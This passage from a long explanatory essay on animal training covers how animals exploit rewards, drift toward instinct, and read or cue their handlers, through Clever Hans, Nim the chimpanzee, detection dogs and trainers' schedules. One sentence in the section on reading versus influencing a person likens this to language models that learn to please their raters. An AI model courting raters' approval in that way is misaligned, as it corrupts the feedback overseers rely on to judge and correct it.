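| Weight of the Pavlovian pull, *ω* | Trials on which the bird waits | Meals in 50 trials |
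|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 48 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 34 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 19 |
| 1 | 24% | 12 |

Even a bird governed entirely by its pull toward the key gets some food. If it pecked on every trial, it would never eat after the light, so the light would stop predicting food and the bird would have no reason to peck. Canceling meals is therefore a poor way to stop the pecking. The penalty weakens the pull, but the bird then pecks less often, gets fed, and regains its interest in the key.

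Under the model, the Brelands and Boakes could both be right about hunger. If hunger made every reward worth twice as much, *v* and both *q* values would double, which has the same effect as doubling *μ*. A bird with *ω* at 0.8 would then wait on 34 percent of trials instead of 38, while one with *ω* at 0.2 would wait on almost all of them. With *ω* at two-thirds, hunger would make no difference. So hunger might worsen drift in strongly affected animals and not in others. This is only a possibility, because researchers disagree about whether hunger changes a signal's pull directly or only after further learning.

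The model is less good at explaining why drift takes so long to appear. A simulated pigeon with a fixed *ω* has no early period of good work like that of the Brelands' pigs, because it starts at 50 percent and moves to its balance point. Dayan and colleagues suggest that an animal new to a task plans ahead, predicting where each act will lead, and later acts out of habit. Planning makes the reward lost to the pull explicit, and so perhaps easier to protect, while habit involves no prediction of consequences. Practice would then effectively raise *ω*. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the pigeon's meals would fall from 48 to 19 a session. Dayan and colleagues didn't simulate this, but they proposed testing it by disabling the brain areas that support planning or habit.

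The same conflict could affect an animal's whole route to food. Dayan and colleagues simulated a learner on its way to food in a maze, then switched on a light elsewhere that had previously signaled food. When *ω* was large, the learner headed for the light from almost anywhere in the maze. Some older experiments on real animals look similar. Hershberger's chicks could reach food only by running away from it, and they couldn't learn to do so. Wolfgang Köhler's dogs ran around a curved fence to get food on the other side if he released them far enough away, but when he released them close to the fence, they ran straight toward the food and failed to reach it. Lesaint and colleagues cite a related experiment in which many people found it hard to learn to earn a reward by not acting.

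### Why some animals go to the signal and others to the food

Rats differ a good deal in how strongly a signal attracts them. In the usual test, a lever appears for a few seconds, and then food arrives in a tray whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach and handle the lever. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait, as *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol* (2026) explains. *Beyond dopamine* (2026) describes a third group that does some of both.

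According to *When cues take the wheel* (2026), both groups learn that the lever predicts food, but sign-trackers come to value the lever more, so it works better for them as a reward in its own right. In the ordinary test they lose no food by this, but they could lose a lot if touching the lever canceled the food, or if they had to give up the lever to be fed.

Lesaint and colleagues used this difference to explain why pigeons in different laboratories behaved differently when pecks canceled food. Their model combines a planning system, which learns that pecking cancels the food, with a simpler one that attaches value to objects such as the key. When the simpler system had a weight of 0.9, the simulated birds kept pecking, like most of the pigeons in the 1969 experiment, while at 0.2 they soon stopped, like the pigeons Sanabria and colleagues studied. The persistent simulated birds also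 moved their pecks to a key that didn't cancel food when they had one.

The explanation is attractive, but Lesaint and colleagues tuned the weights by hand to reproduce what the pigeons did. They also left out the difference in what happened to the light after a peck, which might explain the disagreement just as well. A better test would first use ordinary autoshaping to sort pigeons into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, then start canceling food after pecks. If the model is right, the sign-trackers should lose much more food than the goal-trackers under the same rule.

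Rats can also switch from tracking the goal to tracking the sign as training continues. In *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity* (2025), experimenters trained rats for 12 days and classified them on the fifth. Goal-trackers and intermediate rats later shifted from the food cup toward the lever, as in earlier studies. Females tracked the lever more than males on the eighth and ninth days, but not on the last. The shift toward the lever looks like the slow onset of drift, and suggests that an animal that seems immune after a week of training may not stay that way. However, these rats lost no food by shifting, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have shifted if it meant losing food.

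The order of signal and food also matters. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior* (2025) compared rats that received a signal before food with rats that received it after food. Early in training, the first group approached the food site more during test signals, but by the end the second group did. The result of a single early test may therefore depend as much on that order as on the rat.

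Some evidence suggests that the two tendencies depend on different brain circuits. In *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* (2026), experimenters used a drug to quiet a connection between the hypothalamus and the thalamus in male rats. The rats went to the food cup less often while the lever was out, but approached the lever as much as before. The effect varied between types of rat, and the title attributes it to a "behaviorally flexible subgroup," so the connection may matter little in the others.

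*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) reviews a study that used eye tracking, brain imaging and computer models to look for the same division in people. Human sign-trackers relied mainly on a form of learning that attaches value to cues without working out consequences, while goal-trackers relied more on planning. Lesaint and colleagues had assumed much the same split between their persistent pigeons and those that learned to wait.

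## Animals that read or influence the person giving the reward

A lit key attracts a pigeon because the light comes just before food. When a person hands out the food, their movements also come just before it, and an animal can learn to respond to those movements instead of doing the task. The best-documented example of an animal doing this is a horse.

### A horse that tapped out answers

In 1904 a Berlin horse known as Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. By tapping his right forefoot, Hans answered addition and fraction problems, spelled words from a table of letters, gave the weekday for a date and identified musical notes. Von Osten charged no admission and let other people question the horse in his absence, so fraud seemed unlikely. Thirteen men,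 including a circus manager, examined the performance that September and found no tricks.

The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) compares the horse's answers when the questioner knew the solution with those when the questioner didn't. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They repeated each sum once they knew the answer.

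| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans evidently got his answers from the questioner. To test whether he got them by sight, the experimenters fitted him with large blinders. He was right in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6 percent of the 35 in which he certainly could not. In another 11 trials, he strained so hard to look around the blinders that nobody could tell whether he saw the questioner.

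An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and Hans may have seen past them in 39 of 108 trials. He got 72 percent of these doubtful trials right, compared with 24 percent of the trials in which he clearly couldn't see. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones without sight. That would have raised Hans's score without sight to about 53 percent and made the explanation that he relied on sight look wrong.

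Pfungst found the signals by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly up, and Hans stopped. If the jerk came late, Hans tapped once too often, which looked like a miscount. People also leaned farther forward when they expected a large number, which made Hans tap faster, as if he were hurrying through a long answer.

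Stopwatch measurements generally confirmed that the jerk came before the horse stopped, though the results for von Osten were mixed because his head moved so little. Pfungst got much stronger evidence by making the movements on purpose. He could start Hans tapping by stooping to write a note. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20, and he could get Hans to answer 14 when asked for 3 plus 4. The signals worked reliably up to three and a half meters away and not at all beyond four and a half.

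The questioners didn't know they were giving signals. Pfungst noticed his own movements only after he had seen von Osten's, and some of the others refused to believe they made any. So even an honest person's assurance that he gave no cue is very weak evidence that he gave none.

Pfungst arrived after the training, so his account of how Hans learned is a reconstruction, but it requires only ordinary reinforcement. In his account, von Osten bent down to watch the foot and straightened up when the count was complete. This sometimes startled Hans into stopping, and Hans got a carrot only when it did. Von Osten straightened up every time, even though the pins, balls and spoken numbers kept changing. Hans learned to tap the right number of times without doing the arithmetic that von Osten meant to reward, so this was exploitation as well as handler cueing.

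### Nim and his teachers

In the 1970s Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, tested whether a chimpanzee could make sentences. People raised his chimpanzee, Nim, from the age of two weeks and taught him signs from American Sign Language. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace, Petitto and colleagues analyzed more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations of two or more signs. The order of the signs was far from random and looked like the beginning of grammar. In two-sign combinations, Nim put a verb before *me* or *Nim* 788 times, as in *tickle me*, and after either word only 158 times.

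Then the researchers transcribed three and a half hours of videotape, which showed the teachers' signs as well as Nim's. About 87 percent of his utterances came directly after a teacher's, and 39 percent of these, or about 34 percent of all his utterances, only repeated some or all of what the teacher had signed. Among children at a comparable stage, such repetitions made up 18 percent of all utterances. Nim built on his teachers' signs in 7 percent of his utterances, compared with 21 percent for children building on an adult's words. He also signed at the same time as his teacher in 425 of 585 utterances, while children seldom interrupt.

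When Nim signed after a teacher, about half of his utterances contained none of the teacher's signs, so he did more than copy. But the tapes undermined the evidence for grammar, because his teachers often signed in English word order and at least some of the regularity in his signing could have come from them.

The teachers' signs were in plain view, unlike von Osten's tiny movements, yet neither the teachers nor visiting experts fluent in sign language had noticed how much Nim depended on those signs. "We weren't paying attention to the teacher," Terrace told Columbia Magazine.

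Terrace and colleagues found the same pattern in films of other apes. In one film of the chimpanzee Washoe, all 35 of her sequences of two or more signs followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. One of them, *baby in my drink*, about a doll in a cup, had been taken for a creative sentence, but the teacher had pointed to the doll and then the cup. A few films are a small sample, though the filmmakers had presumably chosen good examples. Terrace later argued in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* that chimpanzees don't even learn words. The 1979 analysis doesn't establish that, because it was about sentences.

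### Detection dogs and what their handlers believe

Dogs that search for drugs or explosives learn to alert, usually by sitting, lying down or barking, when they find a target scent. The handler decides whether the dog has alerted and reports it. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested what happens when the handler is misled about where the scent is.

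Eighteen certified teams of dogs and handlers each made eight short searches, two under each of four conditions. In one condition, the experimenters falsely told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. In another, they hid sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs. A third condition combined the false marker and the decoys, and the fourth had neither. There were no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was wrong.

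The handlers reported 225 alerts. According to Erowid's *False Alerts*, 123 of the 144 searches produced at least one alert.

The average number of alerts didn't differ between conditions, but their locations did. When a paper marker was present, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. Searches without any alert were more common when there was no marker. In a passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the researchers concluded that the paper influenced the location of alerts more than the sausage and tennis balls did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a handler's belief about a spot leads to more alerts there than that such beliefs increase the total. The many alerts in unmarked searches may have come from a more general expectation, since a handler who enters a test of detection dogs probably assumes there is something to find.

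The dogs may have read their handlers, as Hans did, or the handlers may have seen alerts that the dogs never gave. Lit and colleagues concluded only that belief made handlers more likely to identify an alert, and noted that Hans's audience had also interpreted what it saw to fit its expectations. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, list as a limitation that nobody directly observed whether the dogs performed their trained alerts.

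The distinction also matters in court, where an alert can justify a search. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, separate cueing a dog from claiming an alert that never happened. They argue that the experiment doesn't discredit detection dogs in general, but that if a handler passes a hunch to the dog, the dog's alert gives no independent support to the officer's suspicion. They also criticize an Iowa court for reasoning that a handler could have cued the dog only if he knew where the drugs were, since a handler can cue a dog based on a mistaken belief.

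Trainers and handlers denounced the study, and many felt tricked. Lisa Lit told NPR that it was "a real career-ender", and she couldn't get handlers to cooperate in further research.

DeChant and colleagues ran a milder test with 20 professional teams and 39 teams that do scent work as a sport. Each team searched three areas, two with one hidden target each and one with none. The experimenters told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the rest nothing about the number. In the empty area, 40 percent of the professionals and 51 percent of the sport handlers called a false alert. Knowing the number of targets made no significant difference to the rate of false alerts. But uninformed sport teams spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at their handlers about three times as often.

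This is compatible with the earlier result. Nobody told these handlers that a scent lay in a particular spot. Many informed handlers had missed a target in the first two areas and so had reason to expect one in the third, and in a survey afterward the two groups reported similar expectations. A hobbyist's post, *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014), describes another study in which false alerts rose with handler belief, but not significantly. That study may simply have been too small to detect an effect.

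Handlers' expectations can't account for every false alert. Eight of the informed sport handlers had found both targets, so they knew the last area was empty, and two of them still called an alert there. Sport teams' false alerts also came about 20 seconds later in a search than their correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing for a while may alert anyway because alerting has brought rewards. The University of Adelaide's more recent *Hungry scent detection dogs more likely to 'cry wolf'* fits this idea, since hunger makes food more valuable to the dog but gives the handler no information about where the scent is.

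### Reading a person and changing a person

An animal reads a person when it uses what the person does as a discriminative stimulus, a cue to which behavior will be rewarded. It influences a person when its behavior alters what that person will reward later, or how generously. Only influence changes the contingency between behavior and reward. Kelly the dolphin, for instance, could exploit her trainers' rule without changing it. The distinction also applies to language models that learn to please the people who rate them.

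To test whether an animal is reading a person, an experimenter can keep the person from knowing the correct answer and see whether the animal's performance collapses. To test whether the animal is influencing the person, the experimenter has to measure the person's behavior over time and show that the animal caused it to change. The observations of macaques at Uluwatu don't show that the monkeys changed the temple staff's behavior, because the staff were already trading food for stolen property when filming began.

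Pfungst thought that von Osten's head movements had shrunk over the years because he grew less tense as Hans improved. Pfungst couldn't have seen them shrink, but he saw them become larger again when Hans needed retraining after the tests with blinders. Hans's performance seems to have changed his owner's signals, though Pfungst didn't identify any reward to the owner that caused the change.

Police handlers may get such a reward. In most US states an alert by a certified dog allows officers to search a car, according to NPR, and some departments keep money they find. If a handler pauses beside a suspicious car, the dog sits, and the search turns up cash, the pause has led to a reward for both of them. The handler may then pause more often without deciding to. Andy Falco, a former police handler who now testifies for defense lawyers, told NPR that cueing is subconscious at first but suggested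 that it may become conscious. That is one expert's opinion, and he has a professional interest in the question.

Pet owners tell stories of dogs that beg from the one relative who gives in, or that keep limping for sympathy after a sore paw has healed. When a dog whines for food, being fed may reinforce the whining, and the silence that follows may reinforce the owner's giving in. But these stories are anecdotes, and a dog that keeps limping may still be in pain.

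A controlled test of the limp would begin with a veterinary examination to rule out injury. For a few weeks, the owner would then give the dog attention only when it limped, and for the next few only when it walked normally, before switching back. If the dog limped more whenever limping brought attention, attention was maintaining the limp. To show that the dog had also trained the owner, the experimenter would have to let the owner respond freely and measure whether they gave the limping dog more attention once doing so had started to bring them relief, such as an end to whining.

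### Keeping the answer from the people in the room

The simplest protection against cueing is a single-blind test, in which an assistant hides the target and the handler searches without knowing where it is. The assistant says whether an alert was right only after the handler calls it out. According to *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, this is the most common procedure in canine testing. Working teams like it because the handler can reward a correct alert promptly. However, the assistant, who knows where the target is, often stays in the room and may give the location away to the dog or the handler.

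In a double-blind test, nobody in the search area knows where the targets are. One person hides them and leaves, and another runs the test and records each alert before anyone checks it. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed a double-blind certification test for a police dog association in the Pacific Northwest. NPR reported that he rolls dice to choose the hiding places because handlers might otherwise guess his habits. The dog may have to wait for its reward while someone looks up the answer. To avoid this delay, a person who knows the hiding places could watch by camera from another room and signal whether the alert was correct after the handler has called it.

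Blinding had an enormous effect on Hans's scores, but DeChant and colleagues found little effect in dogs. In their study, 14 professional and 39 sport teams searched once while a judge watched and once while the judge faced a wall, and accuracy was similar. They called the second search double-blind, but the judge knew where the target was both times. The judge was a researcher who knew about unintentional cueing, so the result suggests that a careful judge can watch without helping the dog, though a less careful judge might still give cues.

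A trainer could also bring in a second, unfamiliar handler whose habits the dog hasn't learned. But in *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs found fewer targets and were more distracted with a second handler, and three wouldn't work for that handler at all. A poor score with a stranger may therefore mean that the dog had relied on its usual handler's cues, or only that it was unsettled. Keeping the usual handler but withholding the answer from them avoids this problem.

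### Searches with nothing to find

If every training search contains a target, even a handler who hasn't been told where it is knows that the dog should alert somewhere, and may keep leading the dog around until it does. Trainers can prevent this by including blank searches, in which there is nothing to find, and by not telling handlers how many there will be. Ensminger and Papet think that all training and testing should include blank searches.

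At one certification event, Helfers's dice came up with several blanks in a row, and some new teams failed. He told NPR that the handlers "didn't trust their dog" and kept going around the car until they perhaps saw something that wasn't there. His account is an instructor's impression of a few teams, but it matches the many false alerts in the experiments' empty rooms.

A test also needs enough blanks. A team that gives a false alert in one in five blank searches would get through ten blanks without a mistake about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). With 30 blanks, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

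It is less clear whether practicing on blanks makes a team better. DeChant and colleagues found no link between false alerts and how often handlers said they trained with blank or double-blind searches. But the study relied on handlers' memories, and handlers may overstate how often they use methods they think they should. A better study would randomly assign teams to train with or without blanks, then test them all double-blind.

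Most detection dogs get a reward only for finding something, so a dog that correctly ignores twenty empty rooms gets nothing. It might do better to alert when it is unsure about a room. Suppose a correct alert gets one reward and, after the dog has sniffed, the chance that a target is present is *q*. Alerting then gets *q* rewards on average, and moving on gets none. Unless false alerts are penalized, the dog gets more reward on average by alerting whenever there is any chance of a target.

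The trainer can change this by teaching the dog a second signal, such as returning to the handler, that means "nothing here", and rewarding it when it is correct. If that reward is worth *k* times as much as the reward for a find, the signal earns *k*(1 − *q*) on average. Alerting now pays better only when

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If the rewards for a correct alert and a correct "nothing here" are equal, the dog should alert only when a target is more likely than not. If the reward for "nothing here" is a quarter as large, the dog should alert whenever the chance of a target is above 20 percent. A trainer of explosives dogs would probably want the smaller reward, because a missed bomb is far worse than a false alarm.

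A dog can also exploit a reward for signaling "nothing here". Suppose 19 of 20 searches are blank and *k*, the reward for a correct "nothing here" relative to the reward for a find, is a quarter. A dog that never sniffs and always gives the signal earns about 0.24 rewards per search, while a dog that searches perfectly earns only about 0.29. If half the searches contain a target, the first dog earns 0.125 and the second 0.625. The trainer therefore has to plant plenty of targets, and reward the signal only in searches where someone knows whether a target is present. During a real search nobody knows, so the handler could reward a miss.

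These figures are based on the assumption that the dog responds to average rewards, as the litter calculation was for dolphins. They show why the practice could help, but not how much it helps real dogs. A trial would need to count missed targets as well as false alerts, since a dog that always signaled "nothing here" would give no false alerts but miss every target.

### Who decides that the dog alerted

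A handler who doesn't know where the target is can still misread the dog, so someone else has to score the behavior. The trainer writes down beforehand what counts as an alert, for example sitting within a meter of the source for three seconds. A camera records the search, and scorers who know neither the target's location nor the handler's opinion watch the recording separately. If the handler calls an alert and the scorers see none, the handler has probably made a mistake. If the scorers see the dog sit at an empty spot where the handler believed there was a target, it becomes more likely that the handler cued the dog. Repeating the paper-marker experiment with this scoring could show how many of the reported alerts the dogs actually gave.

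DeChant and colleagues examined video of missed targets and found that, before a miss, sport dogs sniffed the target's location about 3 seconds longer than a comparable spot, and professional dogs about 9.5 seconds longer. In at least some of these cases, the dogs seem to have noticed something but didn't give an alert that the handler recognized. In *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection*, dogs looked at the handler more often after marking a wrong sample than after marking the right one. A handler might use such a look as a warning that the dog is unsure, but a dog that looks at its handler can also more easily pick up a cue.

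Scoring is harder in the field, because an empty car doesn't prove the dog was wrong. Handlers often say the dog smelled drugs that were no longer there. That can be true, but if it excuses every failed search, no search can count against the dog. Complete records would at least show how often alerts lead to a find. In one Florida case described by Ensminger and Papet, the handler kept field records only when he made an arrest, so the court couldn't work out how often his dog had alerted without drugs being found.

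Double-blind certification was still "a tough sell" when NPR reported on Helfers's test, partly because handlers disliked hearing that they might be cueing their dogs. Practice still varies widely. Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the field*, surveyed American handlers of explosives dogs and found that 92 percent had to be certified, but 26 percent used no formal training guide. Forty-four percent were unaware of the current national standard for training and certifying such dogs, and 14 percent said their dog was certified under it. Only 62 handlers completed the survey, and a team can train blind without following the standard, so the figures only roughly indicate how common good testing is. Some of the handlers interviewed also found real working conditions hard to recreate in training, and one described searching about 500 cars with nothing to find in any of them.

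## How trainers design criteria, schedules and penalties

Handlers use blind tests and blank searches against one particular failure. Most of what trainers know is more general, such as how high to set the standard, when to signal success, what reward to give, and how to respond to mistakes. Good experiments support some of these practices, while others rest on trainers' experience. Trainers developed many of them mainly to keep an animal working while it learns, so they often do less against exploitation, drift and cueing than one might expect.

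### Raising the standard in small steps

A dolphin's early lessons usually involve a target pole, as Kuczaj and Xitco describe. The trainer first rewards the dolphin for coming near the pole, then only for touching it, and then only for keeping contact while the pole moves. The trainer can then lead the dolphin into a jump by moving the pole through the air.

Each new standard ends the reward for the behavior the dolphin has just learned, so every step involves a little extinction. That can help, because animals vary their behavior more when a reward stops, and one of the variations may meet the new standard. If the step is too large, no variation will meet it, and the animal may quit. The *Training and Behavioral Terms Glossary* (2004) from IMATA, the marine trainers' professional association, lists a similar failure called *abulia*, in which an animal doesn't perform because the trainer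 requires too many performances for each reward.

Trainers know much less about how small the steps should be. In 2002, Kuczaj and Xitco were still asking how many errors a marine mammal can make before it loses motivation. *Effects of Failure on Subsequent Performance in the Bottlenose Dolphin (Tursiops Truncatus)* (Lauderdale, 2015) followed 11 Navy dolphins for three months as they learned to beach themselves. Lauderdale describes the study as the first to analyze types of failed response in the species.

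Trainers' methods for teaching sequences also rest more on experience than on experiments. For example, a sea lion may have to dive into a pool, swim across, prop itself on the edge and roar at the crowd. Marine mammal trainers usually teach the acts separately and then link them from the end backward, starting with the roar, because the last act is closest to the reward. Early laboratory work favored this order, but Kuczaj and Xitco cite later work suggesting that starting from the beginning can be just as effective. They knew of little research that compared the two orders in marine mammals.

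### Percentile schedules

Trainers usually decide by eye when to raise the standard. A percentile schedule replaces that judgment with a rule that rewards a response only if it beats a set share of the animal's own recent responses. Laboratories had used such schedules for two decades when Galbicka's *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994) recommended them for applied work, where they could make training consistent across trainers and still suit each individual.

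The trainer ranks the last *m* responses from worst to best and rewards the next one if it beats the response ranked *k*. The *m* responses divide the scale into *m* + 1 gaps. If the animal isn't improving or getting worse, and each response is independent of the one before, the next response is equally likely to fall into any gap. The probability of a reward is therefore

*w* = 1 − *k* / (*m* + 1).

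Suppose a dolphin's last ten jumps reached 90, 110, 95, 120, 105, 100, 130, 115, 85 and 125 centimeters, in that order. The trainer sets *k* at 7. The seventh-lowest jump is 115 centimeters, so the next jump must be higher than that to earn a fish. The ten heights leave eleven gaps where the next jump could fall, and four of them are above 115 centimeters, which gives the dolphin a 36 percent chance of a fish. After each jump, the new height replaces the oldest one on the list.

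| Next jump | Height to beat | Fish? | Height to beat afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 cm | 115 cm | Yes | 118 cm |
| 112 cm | 118 cm | No | 118 cm |
| 127 cm | 118 cm | Yes | 120 cm |
| 92 cm | 120 cm | No | 118 cm |

The standard rises as the dolphin improves and falls if the dolphin tires. Under a fixed standard of 135 centimeters, none of these jumps would have earned a fish, and the dolphin might soon have stopped jumping.

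Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, tested a version with a target on 30 rats. A rat pressed the left lever as often as it liked, then pressed the right lever to end the trial. At first, a third of the trials brought a food pellet regardless of the number of left presses, and the rats averaged about three left presses per trial. The experimenters then set a target of 12. They compared each run of left presses with the runs from the last 24 trials that were on the same side of the target, and rewarded it if it was closer to 12 than about two-thirds of them. After about 20 sessions, the average had risen to just over 10, although food still followed only about a third of the trials.

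Longer runs usually earned the rats less food because they took more time. Many rats completed trials at about half their earlier rate. A rat that always pressed the left lever once would still have earned a pellet on a third of its trials, because the experimenters rewarded each tie with that probability. One rat did almost exactly this for about 15 sessions and finished nearly 30 trials a minute. Then it too began making longer runs, and its food per minute fell by almost two-thirds. Only one of the 30 rats eventually went back to short runs.

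The rats evidently responded to the better odds of reward that a longer run had at that moment, not to how much they ate over a session. Because a percentile schedule bases its standard on the animal's own past performance, an animal can keep the standard low by performing badly, but almost none of these rats did.

An animal could do even better by working in cycles. Suppose the dolphin jumps slightly higher each time for 20 jumps, then drops back to the lowest height and starts again. With the rule above, it would get a fish for 13 of every 20 jumps, or 65 percent instead of 36. If the trainer compared each jump with the last 20 instead of the last ten, and set *k* at 13, the share would fall to about 37 percent. But with a longer list, the standard takes longer to follow a real change in performance. Some of the rats' runs swung up and down around the target, but this got them no more food.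 Once they overshot 12, the rule favored shorter runs.

Milyko (2011), in *Dissecting the Percentile Schedule Equation*, describes the studies of percentile schedules as successful but few. The studies support using the schedule to change a behavior that someone can rank on a scale, but they don't show how to choose the scale. A dolphin rewarded only for the height of its jumps could reach the required height with a clumsy jump, much as Skinner's pigeons met a standard for speed with tiny pecks.

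### The whistle as a reward and as a marker

*Training Terms* (2019), AZA/AAZK's glossary for zoo staff, points out that a bridge marks the correct act and also signals that more reinforcement is coming. A signal could mark the act without predicting reinforcement. Psychologists use the term "marking stimulus" for an event that isn't rewarding but makes the act it follows easier to remember until the reward arrives. A whistle that regularly comes before fish is more than a marker, because it has become a reward itself.

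Kuczaj and Xitco think the whistle may undermine another common practice, the variable schedule. Many marine mammal trainers recommend giving a fish after, for example, two correct responses, then after five, then after one. This makes sessions less predictable, and behavior learned this way generally lasts longer after the rewards stop. But if a trainer blows the whistle for all 30 of a dolphin's good jumps and gives fish for ten of them, the dolphin is on a variable schedule for fish and a continuous one for whistles. If the whistle is rewarding, the jumps may be less persistent than the trainer expects.

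The size of this effect depends on how rewarding a whistle remains when two-thirds of whistles bring no fish. It presumably loses some value, but learned rewards can support a great deal of work. In a 1958 experiment that Kuczaj and Xitco describe, chimpanzees pressed a key 125 times for each token and needed 50 tokens for a meal, or 6,250 presses in all. Kuczaj and Xitco proposed comparing the usual schedule with one that used a pure marker and another that used no signal between the act and the fish. The experiment would be worth doing because trainers have good reasons to use the bridge but combine it with a variable schedule mostly out of habit.

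A signal for food can also produce behavior by itself, as the lit key did in pigeons. One dolphin regularly heard an artificial whistle before it got a fish. It began to imitate the whistle every time, although it would have got the fish anyway.

### Paying with more than fish

The value of a reward depends partly on what the animal is used to. In a 1972 experiment that Kuczaj and Xitco review, rats that had found 22 food pellets at the end of a runway slowed down when the experimenter cut the number to two. Other rats sped up when the number rose from two to 22. A trainer who starts with generous rewards may therefore get worse performance after reducing them.

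Many trainers vary both what they give and when they give it, so that animals don't form a fixed expectation. A dolphin might get a fish after one jump, a rub after the next, and later a ball or some seaweed. Kuczaj and Xitco report that trainers find this keeps animals interested, but that almost nobody has measured how these rewards change in value over a session or a day.

Trainers usually feed marine mammals their full ration however they perform, so the animals have less to gain from tricking a trainer out of a fish. It is then unclear why they work. Kuczaj and Xitco suggest that a dolphin that isn't hungry may accept a fish much as it accepts a whistle, and may come to sessions for company and stimulation.

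In one case, trainers spent six months teaching a young killer whale show behaviors and cooperation with health care without using food as a reward. They rewarded it only with rubbing, objects and attention. The whale ate at random times during the day, but never during a session or show. It learned as quickly as other whales.

This shows that food rewards weren't necessary for one young whale with attentive trainers. It is weaker evidence that other rewards work as well as food, because this whale might have been a fast learner. Kuczaj and Xitco doubted that the method would replace fish, since the trainers had to work so hard to make every session rewarding.

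Rewards other than food might also reduce drift. The Brelands' animals drifted toward ways of getting food, so an animal that trades a coin for a rub should be less tempted to root at the coin or wash it. The autoshaped rats handled a lever differently depending on the reward it signaled, which supports this. But the whale's trainers weren't testing for drift, and a playful animal might drift toward play instead.

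### Ending the reward for unwanted behavior

Extinction means stopping the reward that keeps an unwanted behavior going. It works reliably on exploitation when the trainer controls every source of that reward. It does not cure drift, because a drifting act, such as the Brelands' chickens dragging capsules into their cages, earns nothing extra.

When a trainer or therapist stops rewarding a behavior, a method called extinction, the behavior sometimes increases before it declines. This increase, called an extinction burst, can spoil the treatment, since an owner who gives in when a dog's whining is loudest has rewarded the loudest whining. Most cases show no burst, although trainers and therapists often expect one. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) reported bursts in 24 percent of 113 sets of data from applied research. They occurred in 36 percent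 of the cases in which extinction was the only treatment, and in 12 percent of those that combined it with other measures. Muething and colleagues (2024), in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, also found bursts in 24 percent of cases, using 108 clinical files. The bursts faded within a session, but they were no smaller when therapists stopped the treatment and later restarted it.

Therapists may have chosen different treatments for different patients, so the gap between 36 and 12 percent doesn't prove that the added treatment prevented bursts. An experiment with rats provides better evidence. In *The extinction burst*, Shahan and colleagues (2025) let rats earn single pellets by pressing a lever, then stopped the pellets partway through a session. Rats with no other way to earn food showed a clear burst. An alternative source that gave one pellet at a time made bursts rarer and smaller,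 and one that gave six at a time reduced them further.

The burst may occur partly because the animal no longer spends time eating. Suppose a rat takes one second to press a lever and four seconds to eat the pellet, so it presses 12 times a minute. If each press still takes one second after the pellets stop, the rat can press 60 times a minute without being any more frustrated or persistent than before.

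Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, found evidence for this in rats and pigeons that had earned food with every response. Every animal showed a burst in the raw counts, but the bursts disappeared when Toler excluded responses made during time the animal would previously have spent eating. In a second experiment, pigeons had fewer bursts if they still got food for free or for doing something else. Shahan and colleagues likewise attribute the burst to the loss of competition from behavior connected with the food.

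The time an animal no longer spends eating probably doesn't explain everything that happens when a reward stops. Epstein (1985), in *The Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, notes that animals also respond with more force, behave emotionally and return to older behaviors that once earned rewards in similar circumstances. A dog whose whining no longer earns a reward may go back to scratching at the door.

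### Rewarding something else

Trainers often combine extinction with a reward for another behavior, which psychologists call differential reinforcement. The trainer can reward an act that the animal can't do at the same time as the unwanted one. A dog that jumps on visitors, for instance, might get a biscuit for sitting. In another version, the trainer rewards the animal whenever it goes a set period without doing the unwanted act.

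Rewarding an alternative behavior discourages exploitation by giving the animal a better way to earn the reward. It can also reduce instinctive drift if the trainer chooses a behavior that suits the species, as the Brelands did with their dancing chickens. But a dog rewarded for sitting instead of jumping may learn to jump and then sit, because the whole sequence ends in a biscuit. The trainer can guard against this by requiring the dog to sit for a few seconds before it gets the biscuit, which separates the jump from the reward. A changeover delay similarly separates a response on one key from a reward on the other.

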